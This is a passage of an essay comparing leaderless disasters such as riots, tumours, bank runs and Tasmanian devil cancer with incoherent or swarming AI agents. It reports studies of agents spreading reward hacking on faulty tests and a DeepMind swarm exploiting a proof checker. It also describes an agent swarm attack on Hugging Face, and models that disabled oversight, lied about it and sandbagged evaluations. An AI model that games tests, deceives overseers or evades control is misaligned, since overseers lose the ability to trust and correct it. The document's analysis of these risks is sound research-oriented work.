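Separating the two explanations would require showing new agents the promising result without any sign of other participants. If they still joined, the aim was enough to attract them; otherwise, the number of participants mattered. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Activity fell sharply by the morning of 12 July, but that doesn't settle the question, because by then the runs of all the attack's main coordinators had ended and the attack had not achieved the agents' aim.

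Of the earlier cases, the attack most resembles a riot with organisers. The shared aim and the coordinators gave agents something to join, and the attack grew large because agents joined quickly. No person planned it, but some of the agents steered parts of it, so it isn't a clear example of harm without a planner. The investigators also warn that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and that it may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

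Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, sees more unity in the group and calls it a tribe. Members of a swarm, such as ants, respond to their neighbours, whereas a tribe shares norms, ideals and institutions. He points out that the agents invented commands such as HOLD and VETO, and that some made sacrifices for the group. He thinks they went through the same steps as human culture, but much faster. A simpler explanation is that language models learn from human writing, which is full of teams and committees, and so reproduce the habits of such groups when they work together.

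In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares such a group to a beehive that may be "better viewed as having one single mind". That view is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding that coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. *AI: the swarm is here*, from the newsletter baronca, argues that no central mind was necessary because the message board let the whole group use each local discovery.

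A forum post, *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, suggests that a sense of belonging also spread. It cites earlier research in which conversation partners changed what a model identified with, such as a single conversation or its whole model family. Agents reading messages from copies of themselves might therefore have started to see themselves as parts of a group. This is plausible, but the post offers it only as a possibility.

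### Experiments on copying

Controlled experiments can separate causes that were mixed together in July. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong. Correct code failed this test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

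Only 7 per cent of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. Many more did so once they could read a record in which a teammate's cheating code was marked as accepted. The percentage that cheated depended on how many such cheats were in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

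Luna's 44 per cent is far above 7 per cent, probably because these agents knew that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In a separate experiment, adding one sentence that told agents this raised the number of cheats from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68.

The table comes close to measuring thresholds, which nobody has managed for riots. With a model, a researcher can start fresh copies from the same point and vary only what they see. About 17 per cent of Terra agents needed no example, another 41 per cent needed one, and about a third did not follow even three. These figures are probabilities for a model rather than fixed traits of individual agents.

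Approval explains part of the copying. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of Luna agents that copied the same code fell from 96 to 68 per cent. The agents that still copied it may have done so because it was the only code they had seen that passed. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats in the record still cheated.

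Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after it was introduced to 30 per cent three rounds later. The share was 44 per cent among agents with at least one cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the others. But the task seems to matter as much as the network, because some agents cheated before any neighbour had, and all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on a second programming problem.

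Vaid, the paper's only author, has a stake in a start-up that simulates groups of agents, and the paper has not yet been peer reviewed. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments he planted the first cheat himself.

### Agents that objected

Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind saw more resistance in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, published on 3 September 2026. Kumari (2026) reports in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the team asked 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical statements. The instructions required genuine proofs. The agents could use a public board, private messages and a shared library of accepted proofs.

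According to Infobae's *Google detectó que su IA hace trampa cuando intenta resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026), the agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. Then one of them found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. The system automatically added each accepted submission to the library, where other agents could read a successful cheat and learn from it. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that the cheat spread in 27 minutes.

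Infobae reports the researchers' finding that nine of the 100 agents exploited the flaw deliberately, and five resisted at first but gave in after seeing others get ahead. Another 24 refused, some of them reporting the cheats, and 62 never noticed the flaw. So 14 of the 38 agents that knew about it (37 per cent) cheated. The five that gave in behaved as Granovetter's model would predict, but most of the agents that knew about the flaw refused to exploit it.

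According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, the agents that objected to the cheat checked suspicious proofs, warned others, organised boycotts, filed complaints and proposed repairs to the checker. They used the same channels that had spread the cheat. Competition may have encouraged them, since every problem "solved" by cheating left one fewer for honest agents to solve. In the Hugging Face incident, each agent had its own task, so one agent's cheating did not harm the others and could help them.

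Vaid notes that the DeepMind agents that reported the cheat had no way to stop it spreading. His own experiments suggest that warnings work better before the record marks a cheat as accepted. After an honest agent's warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if it had not. In the networks, where no code carried such a mark, warnings held cheating to 12 per cent, compared with 30 per cent without them.

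Paglieri and colleagues recommend giving agents open channels that people can monitor, collective rules, and penalties that increase with repeated offences. However, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement rules to gain an advantage over competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Rules designed to resist such exploitation did so in three simulated environments.

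### Copies of one model

About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a single internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies with similar tasks probably have similar thresholds, which makes a group's behaviour more extreme. Suppose that the thresholds in a group of 100 average 25 misbehaving agents, with a standard deviation of only 5. If 20 agents start to misbehave, only about 16 have a threshold that low, so participation shrinks and dies out. If 30 start, about 84 have reached their thresholds, and nearly everyone soon joins. A tester who saw misbehaviour by 20 agents die out would have little warning that it could spread to nearly the whole group if 30 started.

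Correlated behavior can make a group of agents fail together, but it can also protect the group. When Vaid showed 84 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 an accepted cheat, every copy reported the faulty test. A group of these copies would probably have stopped the cheating at once. However, a model's reputation isn't a reliable guide to whether it will do this, because an earlier study that Vaid cites found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

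Copies of a model do not always act alike. All 100 DeepMind agents had the same model and instructions, yet some cheated while others reported them, because they had read different messages and worked on different problems. By contrast, the AI traders in the simulated market all saw the same price at the same moment, and the AI depositors all saw the same withdrawals. How closely copies fail together therefore depends on what they can see as well as on the model they share.

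## Whether such disasters limit themselves

Some harmful processes are self-limiting, meaning that their growth removes the conditions they need to continue. A riot runs out of people willing to join, and a tumour dies with the body that feeds it. Processes without a planner seem especially likely to limit themselves, because nothing in them can foresee a shortage and save resources for later. This suggests the reassuring argument that only a planner could keep harm going until it ruined a whole society, because any other process would end first.

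The argument leaves open how much a process destroys before it stops. In the model of the 2005 French riots, for example, every riot ends because its pool of potential rioting shrinks. If each early rioter brings in R₀ others, the share z of the pool that the riot has used up by the end satisfies

z = 1 − exp(−R₀z).

The riot uses up 31 per cent of the pool if R₀ is 1.2, 80 per cent if it is 2, and 97 per cent if it is 3.5. All three riots limit themselves, but the last stops only when the pool is nearly used up.

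### Tumours that slow down

Tumours grow more slowly as they get bigger. Anna Laird described this in *Dynamics of Tumour Growth* (1964) with the Gompertz curve, on which each doubling takes longer than the one before:

V(t) = V₀ exp((α/β)(1 − exp(−βt))).

A tumour that follows the Gompertz curve never becomes larger than V₀ exp(α/β), where V₀ is its size at the start, α is its growth rate at that size, and β sets how quickly the growth rate falls. Vaghi, Rodallec and colleagues (2020), in *Population modeling of tumor growth curves and the reduced Gompertz model*, tested the curve on 833 measurements from 94 mice with breast or lung tumours. It fitted very well, but exponential growth and the logistic curve, a common model of populations that approach a ceiling, did not.

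A ceiling on a tumour's size protects the patient only if it is lower than the size that kills. Suppose a tumour weighs a milligram, doubles in 30 days at first and has a ceiling of 10 kilograms. If it kept growing at its initial rate, it would reach a lethal size of one kilogram in about 20 months. On the Gompertz curve it takes about 45 months. The slower growth gives the patient about two more years, but the tumour still becomes lethal at a tenth of its maximum size. Real ceilings are hard to establish. According to Vaghi and colleagues, some researchers think the ceiling is the same for all tumours in a species, while others think it can vary by several orders of magnitude.

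A tumour may also harm itself. The signals that attract blood vessels benefit every cell nearby, including cells that don't produce the signals. A cell that stops producing them saves energy and can multiply faster, so its descendants may spread until the tumour no longer has enough blood. Nagy, Victor and Cropper (2007), in *Why don't all whales have cancer?*, called the result a hypertumour, a tumour that grows on another tumour. They proposed that hypertumours could explain why whales have less cancer than their size would predict. Nagy's conference abstract of the same title estimates that a human tumour becomes lethal at 1 to 2.5 kilograms, sometimes before the mutations needed for a hypertumour have arisen. A lethal tumour in a blue whale would probably weigh more than a tonne and take at least twice as long to grow, which would give hypertumours more time to develop.

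The evidence for hypertumours comes from simulations. *Evolution of Proliferation and the Angiogenic Switch in Tumors* (Bickel, Juliano and Nagy, 2014) simulated a tumour in which many competing clones arose at random times. Given enough time, selection pushed the blood supply to a ruinous extreme, with either too few vessels or too many, but the tumours often reached a lethal size first. When Nagy and his co-authors proposed the idea, they knew of nobody who had systematically examined whale tumours for signs of it. The review *What Animal Cancers teach us about Human Biology* still calls their model "largely hypothetical".

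An ordinary cancer dies with its host, since its cells can't live anywhere else. This protects other people but not the patient. It also doesn't lead to milder cancers, because each patient's cancer starts from healthy cells and inherits nothing from tumours that killed their hosts slowly.

### Cancers that outlive their hosts

A few cancers have escaped this limit because their living cells can pass from one animal to another. The canine transmissible venereal tumour, which spreads when dogs mate, began in a single dog. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* dates its origin to about 11,000 years ago, while *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* gives a range of 4,000 to 8,500 years ago. Strakova and Murchison (2014) collected information from 645 vets and animal health workers for *The changing global distribution and prevalence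 of canine transmissible venereal tumour* and concluded that the disease is endemic in at least 90 countries.

The contagious cancer found in dogs does little harm to them as a species. The tumour usually shrinks after three to nine months, and *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* explains that it rarely kills dogs other than puppies and those with weak immune systems. But nobody observed its first centuries, when it may have been deadlier. It is also a biased example, because a contagious cancer that wiped out its hosts would have vanished with them.

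Tasmanian devils have a contagious cancer that is about 40 years old. It spreads when they bite each other's faces, and it kills nearly every devil that catches it. A photographer recorded the first cases in 1996. Australian Geographic (2026) gives the wild population as about 53,000 that year, 17,000 in 2021 and 15,000 now. The University of Tasmania's *Study quantifies devils’ decline due to facial tumour disease* forecasts that numbers will level off at about 12,000. No population that researchers monitor has died out.

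Whether a shortage of hosts can stop such a disease depends on how the hosts meet. If they meet by chance, a disease that each sick animal passes to 3.5 others at full density would start to die out once density fell below 1/3.5, or 29 per cent, of its original level. But devils seek each other out to mate and gather at the same carcasses, so a sick devil may meet nearly as many others when devils are rare. Early models assumed that contacts would stay this frequent and predicted extinction. *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies found the disease spreads through both kinds of contact.

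*Density independent decline from an environmentally transmitted parasite* (Carver, Lewin and colleagues, 2023) describes an outbreak of mange, a skin disease caused by mites, in a wombat population. The population fell by 80 per cent in seven years, and the decline did not slow as wombats became rarer, because they could still pick up mites from their surroundings. Similarly, the chytrid fungus can keep killing a rare frog because the fungus survives in other species.

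The devils' decline has probably slowed. Rough population estimates imply a loss of about 4.4 per cent a year from 1996 to 2021 and about 2.5 per cent a year since then. It is less clear whether the epidemic itself has stabilised. In 2020 Austin Patton and colleagues analysed the genomes of 51 tumours and concluded that the number of devils each sick devil infects had fallen from about 3.5 to about 1. Science News' *A highly contagious face cancer may not wipe out Tasmanian devils* reported that one possible reason was that fewer devils were left to infect.

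Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison (2024), in *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism*, found serious errors in that study. Its genetic data were too sparse to detect mutations reliably, and its estimate of the mutation rate was about 1,300 times their own. They also objected that the researchers had chosen tumours to be as varied as possible, because such a sample can't show how fast a disease is spreading. Storfer and colleagues, some of whom worked on the original study, concede that the estimated mutation rate was too high but report that the fall from 3.5 to 1 remains after correction. Their reanalysis does not fully answer the sampling objection, because it also used tumours from Stammnitz and colleagues, who say their own sample has the same problem.

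Devils may also be evolving resistance. Menna Jones, an ecologist who has studied the disease since 1999, told Australian Geographic that more tumours now shrink and that one population has recovered to about half its former size. Ruth Pye, a vet working on a vaccine, sees no convincing evidence that devils in such populations survive longer. Storfer and colleagues consider extinction unlikely, but in the newest model they cite, devils survive the next 50 generations in only 77 per cent of simulations. Pye's discovery of a second contagious cancer, which is still mostly confined to one area, adds to the uncertainty.

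Even if the Tasmanian devil survives as a species, it has already lost about 70 per cent of its numbers, and this has affected other animals. Where devils have become rare, feral cats have increased and the small native mammals that cats hunt have declined.

### Reindeer, waterweed and rabbits

In 1944 the US Coast Guard released 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea, as emergency food for the staff of a small station. The staff soon left. The reindeer had no predators and could eat lichens that had built up over many years. David Klein's *The Introduction, Increase, and Crash of Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (1968) reports that the herd grew to about 1,350 by 1957 and 6,000 by 1963. Nearly all starved during the severe winter that followed, and in 1966 Klein found only 42. Of these, 41 were female and the one male was probably infertile, so the herd later died out.

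The herd's growth hardly slowed as it approached its limit, unlike that of a tumour on a Gompertz curve. The herd grew by about 34 per cent a year up to 1957 and 28 per cent a year after that. At 30 per cent a year, a herd doubles in about 2.6 years and eats roughly as much in its last 2.6 years as in all the years before. If its food barely replaces itself, about half the store is therefore left less than three years before it runs out. The reindeer weighed much less in 1963 than in 1957, which was some warning, but their numbers alone would have suggested a thriving herd.

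Some invasive species also collapse without human intervention. Canadian waterweed choked British rivers and canals in the mid-nineteenth century and later became much less of a nuisance, for reasons that remain unclear. In 2004 Daniel Simberloff and Leah Gibbons reviewed such cases, found few good records and little firm evidence about causes, and advised managers not to rely on a collapse. In 2017 David Strayer and colleagues pointed out that collapses are often measured as the drop from a population's peak to a later low point. This exaggerates how often they happen, because any population that fluctuates has a peak with lower numbers after it. There is no reliable estimate of how many invasive species decline on their own, and some persist for decades, as the brown tree snake has on Guam since it arrived some 80 years ago.

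A disease can also become milder through selection. The myxoma virus, which Australian scientists released in 1950 to control rabbits, at first killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Within a few years, most wild strains killed between 70 and 95 per cent. Frank Fenner and his colleagues explained that mosquitoes pick up the virus from the skin of living rabbits, so a virus that kills too quickly has less time to spread. Suppose one strain kills in 10 days and reaches a new rabbit every 5 days, while another kills in 25 days and reaches one every 8 days. The first infects two rabbits and the second about three, so the second becomes more common.

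Selection favoured the milder virus because it spread better, but this advantage did not last. Rabbits evolved resistance, and in one population the death rate from a standard strain fell from about 90 to about 25 per cent in seven years. Resistant rabbits can suppress a mild virus before it spreads, which gives stronger strains an advantage. In 2017 Peter Kerr and colleagues reported that viruses from the 1990s were again highly lethal to laboratory rabbits, and that some killed by causing immune collapse. The rabbits survived as a species, but no human society would find survival with such losses reassuring.

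### Evolutionary suicide

In some cases selection drives a whole population extinct, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. It happens when a trait helps individuals outcompete their neighbours but damages something that all of them need, as in a hypertumour. Because selection depends on how well individuals do relative to each other, the trait can keep spreading even as the population heads for extinction.

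*Myxococcus xanthus* is a soil bacterium whose cells gather when they starve and form spores together. Some strains cheat, forming few spores by themselves but more than their share when mixed with cooperative cells. In 2003 Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer put mixed groups through repeated rounds of growth and starvation. Some cheaters became so common that too few cells could form spores, and the population crashed. In some cases all the cells died. In others only the cheaters died, and the cooperative cells recovered.

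Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen proved in 2001 that, in a broad class of models, evolutionary suicide is possible only if the population collapses suddenly instead of dwindling smoothly to zero. Such a collapse can happen, for example, when animals need a minimum number of others to find mates. The population may then look fairly healthy until shortly before it disappears. Proven cases in nature are rare, partly because biologists can seldom reconstruct why a population died out.

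### After prices stop falling

Falling prices eventually attract buyers, which is why the market could recover within minutes in May 2010. But prices may fall very far before buyers return. The Dow Jones lost 89 per cent of its value between 1929 and 1932 and did not regain its peak until 1954.

The wider economy can suffer for years after a financial crisis ends. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff examined 100 major banking crises in *Recovery from Financial Crises* (2014). Income per person took a mean of about eight years, and a median of six and a half, to return to its earlier level. In 45 per cent of cases, the economy shrank again before it had recovered. Christina and David Romer objected that researchers often date crises with hindsight and so tend to pick those with the worst results. Using reports written at the time, they found that losses in advanced countries since 1967 were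 moderate on average but varied widely. Both accounts are compatible with economies recovering eventually, and few of these crises were irreversible in the way that an extinction is.

People would suffer less from such crises if they could recognise a bubble, a rise in prices that is bound to reverse, before it burst. The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can do so reliably. Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested his view in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), using 40 occasions when share prices in an American industry at least doubled within two years. In 21 cases, prices fell by at least 40 per cent within the next two years. Average returns after all 40 rises were not unusually low, but the risk of a crash was much higher than normal, and forecasts improved when they included details such as how volatile prices had been.

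An investor who recognises a bubble may also make it worse. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel found that hedge funds bought heavily into technology shares in the late 1990s and often sold shares before their prices fell, which suggests that many of the funds recognised the bubble. For an individual fund, buying early and selling in time was more profitable than betting against the bubble.

### Obvious at every stage

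Sohl-Dickstein's early-warning claim is reassuring in a different way, because it suggests that people could stop the process before it reaches its own limit. If AI models are simply incoherent, he wrote, this "will be obvious at every stage of development". He also suggested that if intelligence and coherence begin to rise together, developers should worry that a more capable system will consistently pursue a wrong goal. Detecting this would require a dependable measure of coherence, but the measures available so far can rise or fall for purely arithmetical reasons.

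He is probably right about many faults in single systems. A model that gives contradictory answers every day will annoy its users, so its developer has a reason to fix it. But obvious faults in one system may not show what many systems will do together. The high-frequency traders in the flash crash behaved much as they had on the days before. Groups of language models settled on favourite names even when tests of single agents had shown no preference.

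For the claim to reassure us, people must also be able to act in time. If harm doubles every d days and people take r days to respond, it grows by a factor of

2^(r/d)

before the response begins. A two-week delay makes little difference to harm that doubles every year, but harm that doubles every day becomes more than 16,000 times as large. During the worst 14 seconds of the flash crash, nobody could have held a meeting, and the pause that stopped the fall was a rule that already existed.

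Even a slow and obvious danger may be hard to correct. The tumours on Tasmanian devils grow on their faces, where anyone who traps a sick devil can see them. Yet by 2005, nine years after the first photographs of the disease, it had reached more than half of the species' range (McCallum and Jones, 2006, *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*). Wildlife managers tried removing every sick devil from one peninsula, but after about three years they found that this had made no difference to the spread of the disease or the decline in devils.

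Warnings may also have little effect. In Seoul, the police received 11 emergency calls about dangerous crowding before the crush but did not bring the crowd under control. In the mid-1930s, the retired entomologist Walter Froggatt warned that cane toads could become a pest in Australia. The government banned further releases, but lifted the ban within a year. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Acting on a warning usually requires a definite sacrifice to prevent a harm that might never happen. In the study of bubbles, an investor who sold at every sharp price rise would have avoided a crash only about half the time.

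This is a problem for the phrase "at every stage". If incoherent behaviour is visible throughout development, people will also see it during the years when nothing terrible happens. They may reasonably come to treat it as a normal defect, and seeing it will not help them recognise when the danger has increased.

In a footnote, Sohl-Dickstein imagines AI systems outcompeting people at every kind of paid work. People live on their savings for a while, but eventually can't afford food and shelter. He considers this at least as plausible as the standard story of a misaligned superintelligence. The danger would be visible long before it became fatal, but stopping it would require firms and governments to give up something valuable while life was still comfortable.

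A disaster of this kind stops when it runs out of something it needs, and whether that protects the victim depends on what runs out. The flash crash ended when no sellers were left who would accept absurd prices, and the companies whose shares they sold were unharmed. A fatal tumour stops growing only when the patient dies. Many of the limits that protect the victim had to exist before the trouble started, such as an immune system that recognises a tumour early or deposit insurance that removes the reason for a run. Where nobody has built such a limit and none has evolved, the process will still end, but the loss may already be permanent.

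## Where the analogies with incoherent AI break

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because they orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) cites this as an analogy that offers very weak support. The similarities are real, but they do little to explain why the Earth has life.

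Counting similarities is therefore a poor way to judge an analogy. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set three requirements. The two cases must have observable similarities, those similarities must be causally connected to the outcome in the familiar case, and the new case must not be known to lack an essential feature of the familiar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first requirement too strict, because two things can share the same mathematics without looking alike. Microphone feedback doesn't look like a riot, for example, but both grow only if a loop factor is above 1.

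Paul Bartha's more recent account requires a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome in the familiar case. It also requires that no critical difference would prevent the same connection in the new case.

An analogy can become weaker as the two things become more alike. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold works against life. Incoherence may be like the cold in this example. Tumours, like incoherent AI, lack a consistent goal, but they are dangerous because of selection among their cells, not because they lack a consistent goal.

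### The six cases compared

The table below separates the aims of the parts from whatever gives the whole a direction. The speeds are rough.

| Case | Do the parts have consistent aims? | What gives the whole a direction | What links the parts | How fast it runs | What has stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | No, cells have no aims | Selection for cells that leave more descendants | Common descent and a shared blood supply | Years to decades | The body's defences, treatment or the patient's death |
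| Invasive species | Animals seek food and mates; a fungus has no aims | Population growth, sometimes with selection for faster spread | Breeding, predation and infection | Years to decades | Early eradication, natural barriers or a shortage of food or hosts |
| Market crash | Mostly yes | Falling prices that trigger sales | Prices | Minutes to days | Trading halts and returning buyers |
| Bank run | Yes | The expectation that others will withdraw | A shared bank and shared news | A day to several weeks | Deposit guarantees, suspended payments or emergency loans |
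| Crowd crush | Yes, but it hardly matters | Pressure towards a blocked space | Physical contact | Minutes to hours | More room and fewer arrivals |
| Riot | Mostly yes | Participation that makes joining safer or more attractive | Seeing or hearing of other rioters | Hours to weeks | Arrests, tiredness or a lack of recruits |

Having several analogies for the same conclusion adds less credibility here than it usually would, because the source of direction differs from row to row. For example, evidence that AI agents could start a bank run is not evidence that they could evolve like a tumour.

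### Coherent depositors and incoherent machines

Bank runs fail Bartha's second condition as a model of one AI that acts inconsistently. A run happens because each depositor wants to keep their money and correctly works out how. An AI without stable goals lacks the feature that produces the run. Most traders in a crash also consistently try to make money or limit their losses, and the simplest selling programs follow their rules perfectly.

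The conflicting drives inside one AI are more like members of a badly run committee than depositors in a bank run. Each depositor can withdraw money without anyone else's agreement, but the drives have to share the model's output, so a model with two conflicting drives may do half of one thing and half of another.

The comparison works better for groups of AI agents. A shared price or headline aligned the actions of the language-model traders in the simulated market, as consistent reasoning does for human depositors. For this to happen, the agents must respond to the signal in roughly the same way at that moment, but they can contradict themselves later.

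The comparison between a crowd crush and incoherent AI holds only where one program automatically acts on another's output, as some automated trading systems do. A crush looks like a better model because people's aims hardly matter once the crowd is dense. But that is because a person in a packed corridor has to pass on a push, whereas an AI agent can ignore a message.

### Random errors and repeated trials

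Cancer seems to avoid these problems because its cells have no aims at all. But selection gives a tumour a steady direction, which random errors don't have. Suppose that a harmful ability requires four changes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any attempt. If nothing carries over between attempts, the chance that a single attempt produces all four is

(10⁻⁶)⁴ = 10⁻²⁴.

Even 100 billion attempts, roughly the number of cell divisions in a large tumour, would have only about a one-in-ten-trillion chance of producing the ability. If each attempt instead starts from the latest success, each change takes a million attempts on average, so all four changes take about four million. Real selection is slower because a successful variant has to spread before most new attempts start from it.

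A million AI agents that each made a hundred attempts a day would make 100 billion attempts in less than three years. These attempts would resemble a tumour's cell divisions only if successful changes passed to later agents, and researchers disagree about how far AI systems undergo this kind of selection. If successful changes aren't passed on, an incoherent AI may cause many accidents without getting better at causing them.

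The abilities that tumours and invaders use also took millions of years to evolve, and no AI system has a comparable history. This is a good reason to doubt that random errors will produce complicated new abilities. It is less reassuring about planning, writing software and using computers, which developers already train models to do. A faulty AI could use these skills without having to evolve them, just as a cancer cell can reactivate its existing gene for telomerase.

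Defences also take many trials to develop. Immune systems evolved over countless infections, and governments introduced deposit insurance after generations of bank failures. People have had only a few years to learn how groups of capable AI agents fail.

### Hiding and planning ahead

The cases may also make AI look safer than it is, because none of the processes in the table has foresight. A tumour survives a new drug only if some of its cells happen to be resistant. A brown tree snake may get onto a ship, but it doesn't learn when the inspectors are away. Individual rioters, traders and depositors can plan, but a leaderless riot or bank run has no plan for getting around the police or the central bank.

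An AI system could have such a plan. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) examine situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. They think AI systems would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and block countermeasures to cause such a loss of control. Experts disagree about how likely this is.

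In the laboratory, researchers have seen simple versions of the required abilities. Some models disabled simulated oversight when told to achieve a goal "at all costs", then gave false accounts of what they had done. Others did worse than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet keep up the long autonomous operations that a loss of control would require. By July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were coordinating for days.

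An incoherent AI might still deceive people, but it would have trouble keeping the deception going. In one experiment, a game-playing AI excused its failure to answer another player by claiming to be on the phone with its girlfriend. An AI can make an excuse like this without any lasting goal, but hiding a dangerous plan for months requires some consistency, because later statements have to agree with earlier ones. A thousand copies that each invented their own excuse would soon contradict each other.

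Bengio and colleagues distinguish this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions that they gradually lose control without any system working against them. Bank runs and market crashes are more relevant to the passive kind, since neither requires deception. They provide little evidence about how an AI system would behave if it resisted control.

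### What survivors can observe

None of the six cases has come close to ending humanity. Other harms without a planner have been larger. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but humanity survived that too. This record is less reassuring than it seems because, as *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out, observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far.

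*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show how this could mislead us. Suppose that a catastrophe has a probability P of happening on a planet, and that if it happens, there is a probability Q that the planet still ends up with observers. Among planets with observers, the share with such a catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Imagine 200 planets, each with a 0.5 probability (P) of a catastrophe and, if it happens, a 0.1 probability (Q) of having observers afterwards. A hundred escape the catastrophe and have observers. The other hundred suffer it, and only ten of those have observers. So only ten of the 110 planets with observers, or 9 per cent, have a catastrophe in their past. Observers who took that figure as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, and the error grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković, Sandberg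 and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that estimates based on past frequencies therefore systematically understate risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) argues against the claim that survival biases the record. A simple example shows why one might doubt the claim. Suppose we think the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be one in two or one in ten. The chance of surviving five years is about 3 per cent at the higher risk and 59 per cent at the lower. If we have survived five years, we should give the higher risk a probability of only about 5 per cent, so our survival is good evidence that the risk is low. Someone who thinks that observers must take their own survival for granted would reject this calculation.

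The dispute matters less for the cases in the table than for asteroids, because the bias affects only disasters that remove the observers. People can observe the extinction of other species, and processes without foresight have wiped out whole species, including some of Guam's birds and many frogs. Disasters that kill, say, a tenth of humanity would also leave plenty of witnesses, so historians would know if bank runs or riots often killed that many people. But even a long, unbiased record of human crowds and markets is weak evidence about AI systems whose parts differ from people in important ways.

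### Copies, speed and skill

AI systems have three features that could make them more dangerous than anything in the table. The first is that many of them are identical. Depositors differ in temperament and knowledge, which can slow a bank run. Copies of one AI model may respond to the same event in nearly the same way at nearly the same time. The nearest precedent may be Ireland's potatoes in the 1840s. Many poor farmers grew a single variety, the Lumper, from pieces of tuber, so their plants were genetically almost identical, and a mould that could kill one could kill nearly all of them. Unlike those farmers, developers can correct every copy they control with a single update.

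AI systems are also fast. A process that needs 50 rounds to become dangerous takes 50 years among animals that breed once a year, about 200 days among cells that divide every four days, and less than an hour among programs that answer each other's messages once a minute.

No process in the table is both fast and able to develop new abilities. Tumours and invading species can change as they spread, but this takes years. Crashes, runs and crushes can be over within hours or days, and the people in them gain no new abilities. A population of AI agents that changed its own tools and passed on the most successful versions could develop new abilities quickly. Nobody has shown that such a population would get out of hand, but the table has no example of how one would behave.

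The third difference is skill. An AI agent with the right permissions may be able to open a bank account and repair the systems it runs on, while a cell or a toad can do nothing similar. Bengio and colleagues list three features of an agent's surroundings that affect how much harm it could do: how important the systems it works with are, what it has access to, and which actions people have authorised it to take. A confused customer-service chatbot can give bad advice, but an equally confused agent that manages a power grid could cause a blackout. More capable parts can also help prevent harm, as some of DeepMind's agents did when they reported others for cheating.

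Most of the remedies in the table came from outside the process. Doctors treat tumours, central banks lend to other banks during a run, and exchanges stop trading in a crash. But if hospitals, banks and governments all relied on the same AI models, a fault that caused a disaster could also hamper the people trying to stop it.

### Drive or influence

The cases are also relevant to a disagreement about whether incoherence makes a powerful AI safe. Grace explains why even harmless-sounding goals could be dangerous in an agent that always maximised one utility function. Suppose one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy them both, but if both projects might fail for lack of energy, each person has a reason to take energy from the other and from everyone else.

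Grace's pseudo-agents are less relentless than this, so most of their goals would not be deadly. She imagines AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They make plans and forecasts, but they don't build technology to manipulate everyone's brains, because nobody designed them to behave that way. She expects customers to have some reason to prefer such systems, since a relentless maximiser would be hard to use without causing damage. But she thinks customers would probably still choose systems that are more goal-directed than is best for society, because other people would bear part of the harm.

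Lauro Langosco, an alignment researcher, made the opposing argument in a comment on Sohl-Dickstein's post, which *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes with approval. He would ask how much influence a system has on its environment. He argues that too much influence will kill people if it is directed at an outcome they can't choose. Humans may be a hot mess, but they build roads and helicopters, which are unlikely to appear by accident. A reader of the same notes adds that people often sabotage themselves, yet the fate of gorillas depends on humans. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thinks Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable.

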